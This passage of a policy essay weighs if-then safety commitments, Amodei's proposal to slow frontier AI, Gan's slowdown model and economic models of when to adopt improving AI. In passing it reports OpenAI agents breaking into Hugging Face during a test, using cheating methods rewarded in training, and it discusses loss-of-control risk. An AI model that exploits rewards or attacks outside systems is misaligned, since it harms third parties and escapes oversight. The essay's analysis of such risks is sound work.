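Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defended evidence-based policy in the journal *Science* the same year. They want governments to base policy on evidence and to produce more of it. Governments could encourage tests before release, make developers disclose their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Casper and his co-authors ask for similar first steps, such as a register of models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, so the two papers disagree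 less than their titles suggest. Even with better records, a government would still have to decide what to do about a model that looks dangerous while the evidence is thin.

Governments could prepare for AI risks without restricting anything yet. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, advise them to avoid overregulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate well later. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that companies publish how far AI is automating their own research. These measures impose little burden if the danger never comes, but they protect nobody if it comes before governments use that capacity. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a bolder proposal to regulate the most advanced current and future models before they do harm. This looks manageable because only five to ten American firms make such models.

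### Promises that begin with "if"

An if-then commitment lets a developer act early without forecasting when a dangerous capability will appear. The developer promises that if a model shows a certain dangerous capability, a certain safeguard must be in place before work continues. A sceptic who thinks the capability will never appear loses nothing by agreeing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, both work this way. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes Anthropic's policy as a set of extra safeguards that take effect as models reach specified thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies of this kind.

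Such a promise is hard to keep once the condition is met, because by then the model is valuable and rivals are close. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the promise in February when it rewrote its policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's reason is understandable, since a pause by one company may only put a less careful one ahead. But this problem was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise that lapses when rivals are close gives the least protection when competition is strongest.

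The thresholds are also hard to measure. A statement that AAP published about the International AI Safety Report recommends if-then commitments but calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks. Developers usually decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold.

If-then commitments have had some success. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level and delayed parts of the work to strengthen the safeguards. The commitments seem to work when a safeguard delays a company by weeks and to fail when it might lose the company its lead. A law could help, at least within one country, by binding every developer at once.

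### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Seven months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

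He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now argues that researchers can learn a lot from current models about what can go wrong. He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if they gained an extra year or two and spent it on alignment.

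Amodei doesn't want to halt training. He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

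Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic took the first step at once, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In October Anthropic agreed to independent assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. By November METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

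In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit both the overall pace of AI development and the use of AI to improve AI. He recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to build stronger ones, though Anthropic itself will wait 14 days. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will extend the delay if its security still isn't good enough. The Straits Times reported that the extra time helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

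Fourteen days is a very short wait before a new model can help build its successor. If a new model arrived every two months, it would still spend about three quarters of that time on this work, while a 90-day wait would keep it out altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) returns to his earlier comparison of the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. Häggström, who wants the car to stop, revised Amodei's figure to 85 after reading the second essay.

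Outsiders also find it hard to check what Anthropic has done. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in October, as a risk to investors, in its stock market prospectus. The blog concedes that the delay is probably real, because a false statement there carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could settle such questions if they had the access Amodei promised. But TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that the laboratories have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

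Amodei still rejects a pause. He thinks that it is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. TheZvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he holds the last belief, which matters most because his whole plan depends on safety research succeeding in the time available.

### What a slowdown would have to achieve

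Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this dependence in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). His model follows one AI laboratory from the point where AI can fully automate software engineering to the point where AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control.

The laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research that makes models stronger and research that makes them safer. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects every later model. The danger at any moment is

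(danger of running the current model + danger of moving to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

Adding about 0.7 to S halves the danger. The longer a model is in use, the more chances it has to escape control, so the danger of running it grows with time. The danger of moving to a stronger model depends on how far capability advances, regardless of speed. A slower laboratory takes the same steps but spends longer on each, so the extra time helps only if researchers use it to add enough to S to offset the danger of running each model for longer.

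A regulator in Gan's model wants to make two promises. The first is a risk ceiling, which limits the danger in any month to about 1.6% for each of three companies. The second is a development deadline, which says that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival could overtake. Development at full speed takes 18 months, so the laboratory has 30 months.

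Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If the laboratory put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months in Gan's scenario, or about 17 months in total, which is within the 30 months available. But if safety research were half as productive, the same work would take more than 34 months, and the laboratory could not keep both promises under any policy. To keep both, safety research must be at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

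That minimum leaves no computing power for building stronger models, so Gan also looks for plans a laboratory could carry out. In the safest, it does nothing but safety research for 12 months and then follows its original path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it can keep to that path with an eighth of its computers instead of half. It puts all the rest into safety. Two cheaper plans leave something for customers:

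| Plan | Productivity needed to keep both promises | Risk at the assumed productivity | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | None | None |
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare computing power on safety | 69% | 2% | All | 13% |
| 12 months of safety research, then the usual 5% on safety | 108% | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |
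| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% on safety | 100% | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |

Gan compares a risk of 75% at full speed with 8% under the safest plan, but the 8% figure applies when productivity is only 69% of what he otherwise assumes. At that lower productivity, a rough calculation with his equations puts the full-speed risk at about 88%, so a fairer comparison favours the plan even more.

The five-year loss of 13% looks small only because the services are worth so much more at the end. Customers would get nothing for two and a half years, and few companies could survive that long without customers unless a government paid them to.

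These percentages are estimates, and their main inputs are judgements from *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group assumed a 75% risk at full speed, a 40% risk under a good system of regulation, 18 months between the two milestones and about a year before China could catch up. It gave the risk figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. Gan then inferred how productive safety research is from the drop from 75% to 40%, so that number also comes from a guess.

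Other people's guesses are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk were 5%, the safest plan would cut it to well below 1% at the same cost to customers. That might still be worthwhile, but the decision would be much closer.

The ceiling is also less strict than it looks. The AI Futures Project suggested a limit of roughly 1% risk a month for each company and admitted that this is enormously high, since American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. In Gan's scenario, if the companies stayed at their limits for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The plans in the table have a lower chance because they stay well below the ceiling most of the time.

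Slowing down can also raise the risk. If safety research achieved nothing, a rule that reserved most computing power for customers and safety would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that made laboratories do their research with models almost two years old would raise it by 16.8 points. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a tiny version of this second rule. An early pause would still lower the risk a little, because computing power would keep growing and the laboratory would later pass through the dangerous levels more quickly, though people who worry about a compute overhang think that passing through them quickly is itself dangerous.

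Gan also models when to pause. In a scenario where most of the danger comes in the last three months, a 12-month pause is usually best at the very start. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a powerful system to study, which favours a late pause. In Gan's scenario, a later pause is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the earlier knowledge becomes useless along the way. Even then, the best late pause leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate one.

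Both of a regulator's promises therefore depend on a number that nobody has measured. Gan is right that Amodei's view that today's models make safety research far more productive is a reason for optimism, but a regulator can't rely on it. Testing predictions about how safeguards will hold up in stronger models, as suggested earlier, would begin to measure that number.

### The case for less alarm

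Some critics think the danger is too speculative to justify slowing AI development. Two of them, writing in the Breakthrough Journal, have spent much of their careers arguing against environmental alarm and claim no expertise in AI. They argue that every high-profile incident involved models in training or in tests that pushed the models to their limits. In the Hugging Face incident, they say, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, and the agents used methods they had learned in training, where undetected cheating earned rewards. They also call misalignment an incoherent idea because the word is used both for a model that follows a harmful instruction and for one that disobeys a harmless one. They think people misusing AI is a greater concern.

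Their explanation of what happened at Hugging Face is plausible but not very reassuring. Although the exercise was a test, the agents attacked a real company. As Amodei fears, a laboratory that accidentally rewarded cheating this year could do so again next year with a stronger model. The complaint about the word is fair, but a regulator doesn't need a theory of alignment to forbid agents from breaking into other companies.

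A Bloomberg editorial, published in The Korea Times in October as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, is more moderate. It argues that experts don't agree that extinction is likely, that newer models often do better on safety tests, and that known security practices could have prevented the recent incidents. It recommends prudence, which in practice means that Congress should clarify who is liable for harm, fund more testing, and require companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and incidents.

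A reader could agree with the whole editorial and still support most of the early safeguards that Bommasani and Casper want. The remaining disagreement is over whether to slow the training of stronger models. On that question, the lack of an expert consensus proves little, because a catastrophe with a 5% chance of happening is unlikely, yet that risk would be intolerable in an aircraft.

### Restraint is also a bet

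A government that slows AI before anyone understands the risks is also acting early, and most of the objections to optimistic forecasts apply to that decision too. The "if and then" reasoning that Nordmann criticizes can just as easily start from a possible disaster. For example, someone could treat a possibility as established by arguing that developers must stop today because AI might soon build its own successors, those successors might escape control, and nobody can prove otherwise.

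A pause, like an early deployment, relies on expected improvement. A hospital that buys a faulty AI scribe is betting that the errors will decrease, and a government that orders a pause is betting that safety research will get results. Neither should accept that bet without a deadline and a measure of progress. Anthropic has set a January date for its delay but has published no measure, and it alone decides when the work is good enough. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI, which seems right for delays as well as releases.

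Restraint has the disadvantage that when a government holds a model back and nothing bad happens, people learn almost nothing about how dangerous it was. If a company had released the model without incident, they would have learned that it was probably less dangerous than they feared. Amodei's warning about a swarm that takes over the internet is better than most because it has a date. But if developers slow down and no swarm appears by next September, he can credit the slowdown and his critics can say the danger was never there.

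Restraint and going ahead differ most in what happens if they turn out to be mistakes. A government that pauses training for a year without good reason can lift the pause and get the stronger models late, but nobody can undo a permanent loss of control. A pause can also do irreversible harm, because people may die waiting for a cure, so the size of restraint's advantage depends on how soon stronger models would save lives. The advantage also applies only to the worst risks. An AI scribe that mishears an accent doesn't threaten a permanent loss of control, and a regulator who banned it because of a forecast would be making the same mistake as a buyer who trusted one.

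What people lose through restraint also depends on what a government restricts. The AI Futures Project's simplest option is a temporary pause on stronger models, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A hospital could keep using the models it has and might even pay less for them. Gan's safest plan also counts as slowing down, but it cuts customers off, so patients would notice the change.

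Rules, like an AI scribe that a hospital depends on, can be hard to remove. Officials build careers around them, and large companies may welcome requirements that smaller rivals can't meet. A law that expires after two years unless legislators renew it would limit this problem. Doing nothing would not prevent bad rules from becoming entrenched, because legislators tend to write their worst rules after a disaster. In *Going faster will only slow AI down*, Thornhill fears that without stronger safeguards, an AI disaster could set off public fury and regulatory overreaction. Kalra, who argued for selling driverless cars early, had the same fear about them.

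## Whether faster improvement favours acting or waiting

If AI scribes will be much better next year, a hospital has a reason to wait until then to buy one. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg made this argument about technology in general in 1976, in an article reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983). He thought economists studying how quickly firms adopt inventions had neglected what buyers expect to happen next. A firm that puts off a profitable purchase may be acting sensibly if it expects a better version, even though the delay looks irrational to anyone who assumes the technology will stay the same.

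Say a hospital can install an AI scribe for $1 million and save $300,000 a year with it. Over five years it gains a net $500,000. But if a much better scribe arrives after two years and the hospital switches to it, the old one has cost $1 million and saved only $600,000, so the hospital would have done better to wait. Faster progress shortens the time a buyer has to earn back the price. A government that speeds up innovation can therefore slow adoption, at least for a while.

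Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, modelled firms that expect the best current technology to improve, tested the model's predictions and found support for Rosenberg's argument. Buyers seem to consider expected improvement, which can lead them either to wait or to buy.

In this example, the hospital benefits from later progress only if it buys again, and it learns nothing while it waits. Both assumptions are too simple for AI, because a vendor may update an installed system and a hospital can try a system on a small scale while waiting.

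### Deploying, waiting or running a pilot

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, allows that faster improvement could favour either acting or waiting. He is a venture investor whose firm specialises in AI and business software, and he discloses that he may hold investments that the subject affects. Still, his model often favours delaying the full purchase, which doesn't obviously serve his financial interests.

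In the model, a system earns a firm A × k × m in each of two periods. Here m is the quality of the AI available at the time (Tewari calls it the frontier), k is how well prepared the firm is to use it, and A is how much the work is worth. Take a hospital where A, k and today's m all equal 1, and count in millions of dollars. The system earns $1 million in the first period, but installing it costs $1.5 million, which the hospital can't get back. By the second period m will have risen to either 1.5 or 2.5, with equal odds. A dollar in the second period counts as 90 cents today. The hospital can do one of the following:

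- Deploy now. It loses 0.5 in the first period. The installed system has an upgrade capture of 20%, so it receives a fifth of any later progress. The frontier rises by 1 on average, so the hospital's own system improves from 1 to 1.2. Deploying is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 0.58.
- Wait. It pays nothing now and installs the later system only if that is worthwhile. At a frontier of 1.5 the system just covers its cost, and at 2.5 it earns 1 more than it costs. Waiting is worth 0.9 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.45.
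- Run a pilot. It pays 0.1 for a small trial that earns nothing but raises k from 1 to 1.2. The later system then earns 0.3 or 1.5 more than it costs. The pilot is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × (0.3 + 1.5)/2 = 0.71.

The pilot is best, and deploying beats waiting. The next table adds a case with faster progress, where both possible frontiers are higher by 1, and a case with the same average but a more uncertain outcome. It also has a row for a system that captures 90% of later progress.

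| | Frontier 1.5 or 2.5 | Faster progress: 2.5 or 3.5 | More uncertainty: 1 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy, capturing 20% | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Deploy, capturing 90% | 1.21 | 2.02 | 1.21 |
| Wait | 0.45 | 1.35 | 0.68 |
| Run a pilot | 0.71 | 1.79 | 0.85 |

When upgrade capture is 20%, faster progress raises the value of every choice but makes waiting much more valuable than deploying. A hospital that has waited gets all of the extra progress, worth 0.9, while one that has already deployed gets a fifth of that, or 0.18. Tewari calls this the AI waiting paradox. If the hospital learns nothing from deployment, faster progress favours waiting whenever the chance that a later installation will be worthwhile exceeds the upgrade capture.

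Greater uncertainty also favours waiting. A hospital that waits can refuse a disappointing system and buy a good one, so it gains from a wider range of outcomes, while a hospital that has already deployed gets the average outcome. In the last column, waiting overtakes deploying with 20% capture even though expected progress is no faster.

With 90% capture, deploying has the highest value in every column. Deploying and the pilot are worth the same at a capture of 34% in the first column and 77% with faster progress. More progress doesn't always raise this break-even capture. In Tewari's example, it is about 66% when he expects the frontier to reach 1.4, 48% at 1.8, and 73% at 2.4. It falls at first because a little more progress makes a flexible system more valuable, then rises because a lot more progress makes it better to be prepared and uncommitted.

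An AI scribe that runs on the vendor's servers may get nearly all the benefit of better models, because the vendor can swap the model overnight. The Department of War demands replaceable components to try to get the same benefit for weapons and office systems. But upgrades can be slow to reach hospitals, as Epic's second sepsis model was. Flexibility also costs money, which Tewari admits his own model leaves out.

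### What the pilot has to teach

A pilot is worth running only if the hospital learns something it can still use with the next model. In the example, the hospital should spend up to 0.36 on the pilot, and up to 0.54 if progress is faster, because better AI makes preparation more valuable. If the pilot teaches nothing that lasts, the hospital ends up 0.1 worse off than if it had just waited.

This is a useful test for the many pilots that organisations now run. Learning which patients' accents cause errors, or how long doctors take to check a note, will probably help with any scribe, but learning to phrase instructions for one model may not. Tewari also advises firms to decide beforehand which results would lead them to deploy and which would make them stop, because otherwise a pilot can go on costing money indefinitely.

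The worked example makes two assumptions that may understate the value of deploying. The first is that the hospital can't buy twice, so it keeps its first system even if a far better one appears. With faster progress, letting it spend another $1.5 million on a new system whenever that is worthwhile raises the value of deploying at 20% capture from 0.76 to 0.99. The second is that the hospital learns nothing from daily use. If it learned as much from use as from the pilot, and could also buy again, deploying would be worth 1.42, slightly more than waiting. The pilot would still be worth more, at 1.79.

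If a system earns back its cost before the next one arrives, deploying it is at least as good as waiting, because the hospital has lost nothing and can still buy whatever it would have bought later. This assumes that the old system doesn't make the new one harder to install. Cheap subscriptions to AI tools often meet the condition of earning back their cost in time, but a system that requires a hospital to rebuild its records probably doesn't.

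To account for rivals, Tewari subtracts what the firm would lose to them from both the value of waiting and the value of the pilot. With faster progress and 20% capture, deploying beats the pilot only if that loss exceeds $1.03 million, more than the system earns in the whole first period.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured upgrade capture or the value of pilots across real firms. Still, the numbers show that expecting a system to be much better soon is not enough reason on its own to install it today.

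### When other people bear the harm

Tewari's firm counts only its own money, so if a scribe records the wrong drug, the patient's injury doesn't enter the calculation. Acemoglu and Lensman instead ask what would be best for a whole society that gets the benefits and suffers the damage.

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, in which it turns out to have very harmful uses in many sectors at once, but nobody knows beforehand whether it will. If a disaster happens, some sectors can return to the old technology and others cannot. They give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harm learning.

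People become more optimistic the longer they go without a disaster. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive if so, then μ falls by λ × μ × (1 − μ) a year while none occurs. Acemoglu and Lensman start with μ at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser disasters as well. They set λ at 5% a year, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. If none has occurred, μ falls to about 13% after ten years, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40.

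A sector should switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss

where η is the probability of being stuck after a disaster, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at one half, and the loss is what being stuck would cost over all the years that follow. At the start, μ × λ × η is 0.5% a year. A sector with modest potential damage can accept that risk fairly early, while a sector with large potential damage has to wait until μ is much lower.

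So adoption should be gradual. If every sector switched at once and a disaster followed, half of them couldn't go back. It should also be convex, which means slow at first and faster later. Once μ is small, it halves about every 14 years, and each time it halves, a sector can accept roughly twice the loss. The number of sectors that can safely switch therefore grows faster and faster. (This shape depends on sectors differing in how much damage they could do. If they differed in how much they gain, learning would push towards fast adoption at first and slower adoption later.)

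In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the old technology grows by 2% a year and the damage in a sector is between one and five times its output. They compare a new technology that grows by 2.6% a year with one that grows by 3.8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years for the slower one and almost 60 for the faster one. The other figures in this table come from a rough calculation with their equations:

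| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors switch after | 18 years | 9 years |
| Half of sectors have switched after | 35 years | 48 years |
| All sectors have switched after | 43 years | 59 years |
| All sectors have switched, with future output discounted at 5% a year instead of 4% | 36 years | 32 years |

Faster growth leads the first sectors to adopt the new technology earlier, because it becomes clearly better than the old technology sooner. After about 22 years, faster growth instead delays adoption in the remaining sectors.

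There are two reasons for the slowdown. First, damage grows with the technology's abilities. At a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that starts at $1 billion a year is worth $71 billion today if it grows by 2.6% a year, but $500 billion if it grows by 3.8%. Second, a short delay matters less. If the benefits ahead are worth 500 times this year's benefit, giving up one year of them is a small loss, while a disaster could spoil all the rest.

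### How much to trust the result

The last row of the table shows that this argument depends heavily on the discount rate. A growth rate of 3.8% is only just below the discount rate of 4%, so the distant future matters a great deal. With a discount rate of 5%, the faster technology should reach every sector first. Faster growth still means slower adoption eventually, but for these two growth rates the switch comes only after every sector has adopted. Reasonable people disagree about discount rates by more than one percentage point, so the claim that faster improvement calls for slower adoption is not robust in this example. The case for gradual adoption is much more robust, since adoption takes three decades even on the faster timetable.

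The result also depends on the potential damage growing as the technology becomes more capable. If the damage is a fixed amount, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth should speed up adoption. The same is true in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, because those sectors would keep using the technology even after a disaster. An AI that finds security flaws could do more damage as it becomes more capable, so it probably fits the main version of the model. The risk from an AI scribe that mishears drug names should shrink as the scribe improves, so this case fits neither version.

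Private firms switch to the new technology too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In one illustration, a firm that could do damage of 4 bears only 2 of it. With the slower technology, all firms would then have switched after about 31 years instead of 43. A sector that should switch last may also switch first, because AI that spreads disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platform that hosts it.

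A tax equal to the expected damage that a firm doesn't bear would correct this, but the government would need a different rate for each sector and detailed knowledge to set each one. A single tax rate would delay adoption in every sector without necessarily correcting the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using it until a set date while letting the others choose freely, and they prove that some rule of this kind improves on leaving firms alone.

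In the first 18 years of the slower timetable, no sector uses the new technology, yet society oddly grows steadily more confident that it is safe. This is because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many people use the technology. They defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. That seems plausible for cyberattacks, which researchers can study in a laboratory, but much less so for the effect of chatbots on a generation of students.

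### When only use reveals the harm

Gans assumes the opposite in his model, where people start learning only once they adopt the technology and learn more as adoption increases.

In each of two periods, full adoption brings a benefit b. If AI is harmful, full adoption also does damage d, which is larger than b, so a planner who knew about the harm would not adopt. The planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ and chooses what share of society adopts it in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals that share, so adoption by a fifth of society gives a one in five chance of discovery.

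Take a benefit of 1, damage of 3 and a discount factor of 0.9. Without any learning, adoption makes sense only if μ is below 1/3. Now let μ be 45%. Full adoption in the first period has an expected loss of 3 × 0.45 − 1 = 0.35. But it reveals for certain whether AI is harmful, and there is a 55% chance that the planner can go on to enjoy the benefit with confidence, which is worth 0.9 × 0.55 × 1, or about 0.50. Adopting everywhere at once is therefore better than never adopting, even though the planner expects to lose by it at first. This holds for any μ below

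(1 + 0.9) × b / (d + 0.9 × b)

which is about 49% here.

All this assumes that the planner can withdraw the technology at no cost. The next table gives the best share of adoption in the first period under different assumptions:

| Probability that AI is harmful | Nobody can learn | Use reveals harm, adoption is reversible | Use reveals harm, adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Everyone | Everyone | About 60% |
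| 35% | Nobody | Everyone | A little under half |
| 45% | Nobody | Everyone | Nobody |

(The figures come from working through the payoffs that Gans sets out. At least one formula printed in his 2024 manuscript contradicts its own proof.)

When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes partial adoption more attractive. An optimist who would otherwise have adopted everywhere should hold back part of society until there is more evidence. A mild pessimist who would otherwise have refused should let some people try, because the rest can follow if nothing goes wrong. A strong pessimist should still refuse. Gans's work therefore supports rapid release less than people sometimes think. The case for speed is clear only when adoption is reversible and the harms can't be discovered without use.

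His assumption about how people learn is also as extreme as the one he criticises. In his model, a trial with 5% of users has only a 5% chance of revealing a danger, but for many harms a small trial would reveal most of the problems. If that trial had a 90% chance of revealing the danger, it would be worth about 0.40 with μ at 45%, compared with 0.15 for adopting everywhere at once. Large-scale release is the better experiment only for harms that emerge at scale, such as a change in how a whole society gets its news.

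Gans keeps the benefit the same in both periods, so he doesn't address expected improvement directly. A small change to the example shows its effect. If μ is 50%, it is slightly too pessimistic for early adoption to be worthwhile. But if the next version will bring a benefit of 1.5 instead of 1, early adoption is worthwhile, because knowing whether the technology is safe becomes more valuable. Faster improvement then favours acting, but only if what people learn from the present version also holds for the next one and they can still withdraw if the technology turns out to be unsafe.

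Gans also considers ways to limit the damage from AI, such as better cybersecurity or support for people who lose their jobs. When adoption is reversible and only use reveals harm, these measures weaken the case for adopting early, because there is less to gain from finding a harm early if it would do less damage. He recommends funding several different AI designs as well, which would make adoption easier to reverse because society could switch to another design if one proved harmful.

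### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People usually learn about a technology both by using it and as time passes. Doctors using an AI scribe will find some faults within days, but other harms, such as junior doctors forgetting how to write a good note, may take years to appear no matter how many hospitals take part. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning together.

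In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back down. Nobody knows whether the technology is good or bad for society, but the firm and the regulator learn more as the scale increases and as time passes. The two kinds of learning can interact. A regulator would learn different things from a thousand hospitals using an AI scribe for one year than from ten hospitals using it for ten years, but even with both it might miss a side effect that appears only after long use on a large scale. New evidence can also change what earlier results meant.

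The firm is hard to regulate because it may know more than the regulator and is too eager to scale up. It feels the gains more strongly than society does, or the harms less strongly. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period. The firm pays nothing as long as it stays under the cap, which moves as public evidence comes in.

The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and knew only what is public. It then makes that path the maximum. For an AI scribe, it might allow ten hospitals in the first year, a hundred in the second if no serious harm has appeared, and a thousand in the third. If doctors began to report dangerous errors during the first year, the cap would stay at ten.

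This works because the firm remains free to go more slowly. If an overeager firm stops at 30 hospitals when it could have had a hundred, it has probably seen something discouraging in its own data or expects to learn something important soon. A regulator that knew the same things would also want it to stop. If the firm has good news, the cap holds it back and society loses some benefit, but society does no worse than it would with the regulator in charge. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however eager it is.

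They also prove that, among policies with the same guarantee, this is the only one a regulator would still want to follow later, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. This matters because firms anticipate that a regulator may change its mind. For example, if a tax on growth makes a firm stop too early, the regulator will be tempted to drop the tax, and a firm that foresees this may stop early to get the tax dropped.

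The proofs don't show how high the cap should be. A regulator still has to estimate the benefits and harms, which is the hard part. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that whatever harms society also harms the firm, if less severely. A platform that makes money from disinformation doesn't fit this assumption, and a regulator could learn little about the danger from how fast the platform was willing to go. They also assume the firm has no rivals, at home or abroad. If adoption is easy to reverse, a cap designed for irreversible growth will be too strict.

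Slower growth can also give people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this by letting a bad technology become a good one at some rate, which is lower when the technology is already in wide use. The best policy is still an adaptive speed limit, but it now depends on how fast people can fix the problems. Li Gan's model of a slowdown depends on the same unknown.

The cap can limit how far a company develops a technology as well as how widely people use it. Faster improvement makes such a cap more important, because companies will want to move to the next level of capability before the evidence about the last one has arrived. It also makes a badly chosen cap more harmful, because people lose more by waiting for a system that turns out to be safe.

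An argument from expected improvement therefore also depends on facts that the forecast doesn't supply. For an AI scribe that a hospital can switch off and a vendor keeps up to date, these facts mostly favour starting early on a small scale. A powerful model that anyone can download is a harder case, because its owner can't recall it and its dangers grow with its abilities. The table shows which assumptions lead to which advice.

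| If this is true | The advice is | Model |
|---|---|---|
| An installed system gets little of later progress | Wait or run a pilot, and more so if progress speeds up | Tewari |
| An installed system gets most of later progress | Deploy now | Tewari |
| A cheap trial teaches lessons that outlast the current model | Run a pilot early and commit late | Tewari |
| Time reveals the danger, damage grows with ability, and some users will be stuck | Adopt gradually, with the most dangerous uses last; faster progress can mean slower adoption | Acemoglu and Lensman |
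| Time reveals the danger and damage is a fixed amount | Adopt sooner if progress is faster | Acemoglu and Lensman |
| Only use reveals the danger, and adoption is reversible | Adopt quickly, even if somewhat pessimistic | Gans |
| Only use reveals the danger, and adoption is irreversible | Optimists should hold some users back, and mild pessimists should let some start | Gans |
| Use and time both reveal the danger, growth is irreversible, and the firm may know more than the regulator | Cap the speed of growth and move the cap with the evidence | Koh and Sanguanmoo |

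## Which AI limitations have disappeared, and how fast

The economists' models assume a pace of improvement, but a hospital deciding whether to wait for a better AI scribe has to estimate it. Researchers have measured progress mostly in software, mathematics and puzzles, where it has been extremely fast. It is much harder to predict from those results when a particular tool will stop making a particular mistake.

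### The time horizon

Tracking AI over many years is difficult because models soon master each test, and scores on the harder test that replaces it aren't comparable. METR, the non-profit that examined Anthropic's progress, gets around this by rating each task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model has an even chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the procedure is roughly this:

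1. METR collects software tasks that a program can mark automatically. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about a day.
2. It pays professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. It runs the model six times on each task.
4. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%.

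The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of four hours has an 80% chance on a task of one hour.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon is also more reliable on some two-hour tasks than on others, rather than having an even chance at each. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

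METR's estimates have risen more than 250-fold in three years:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
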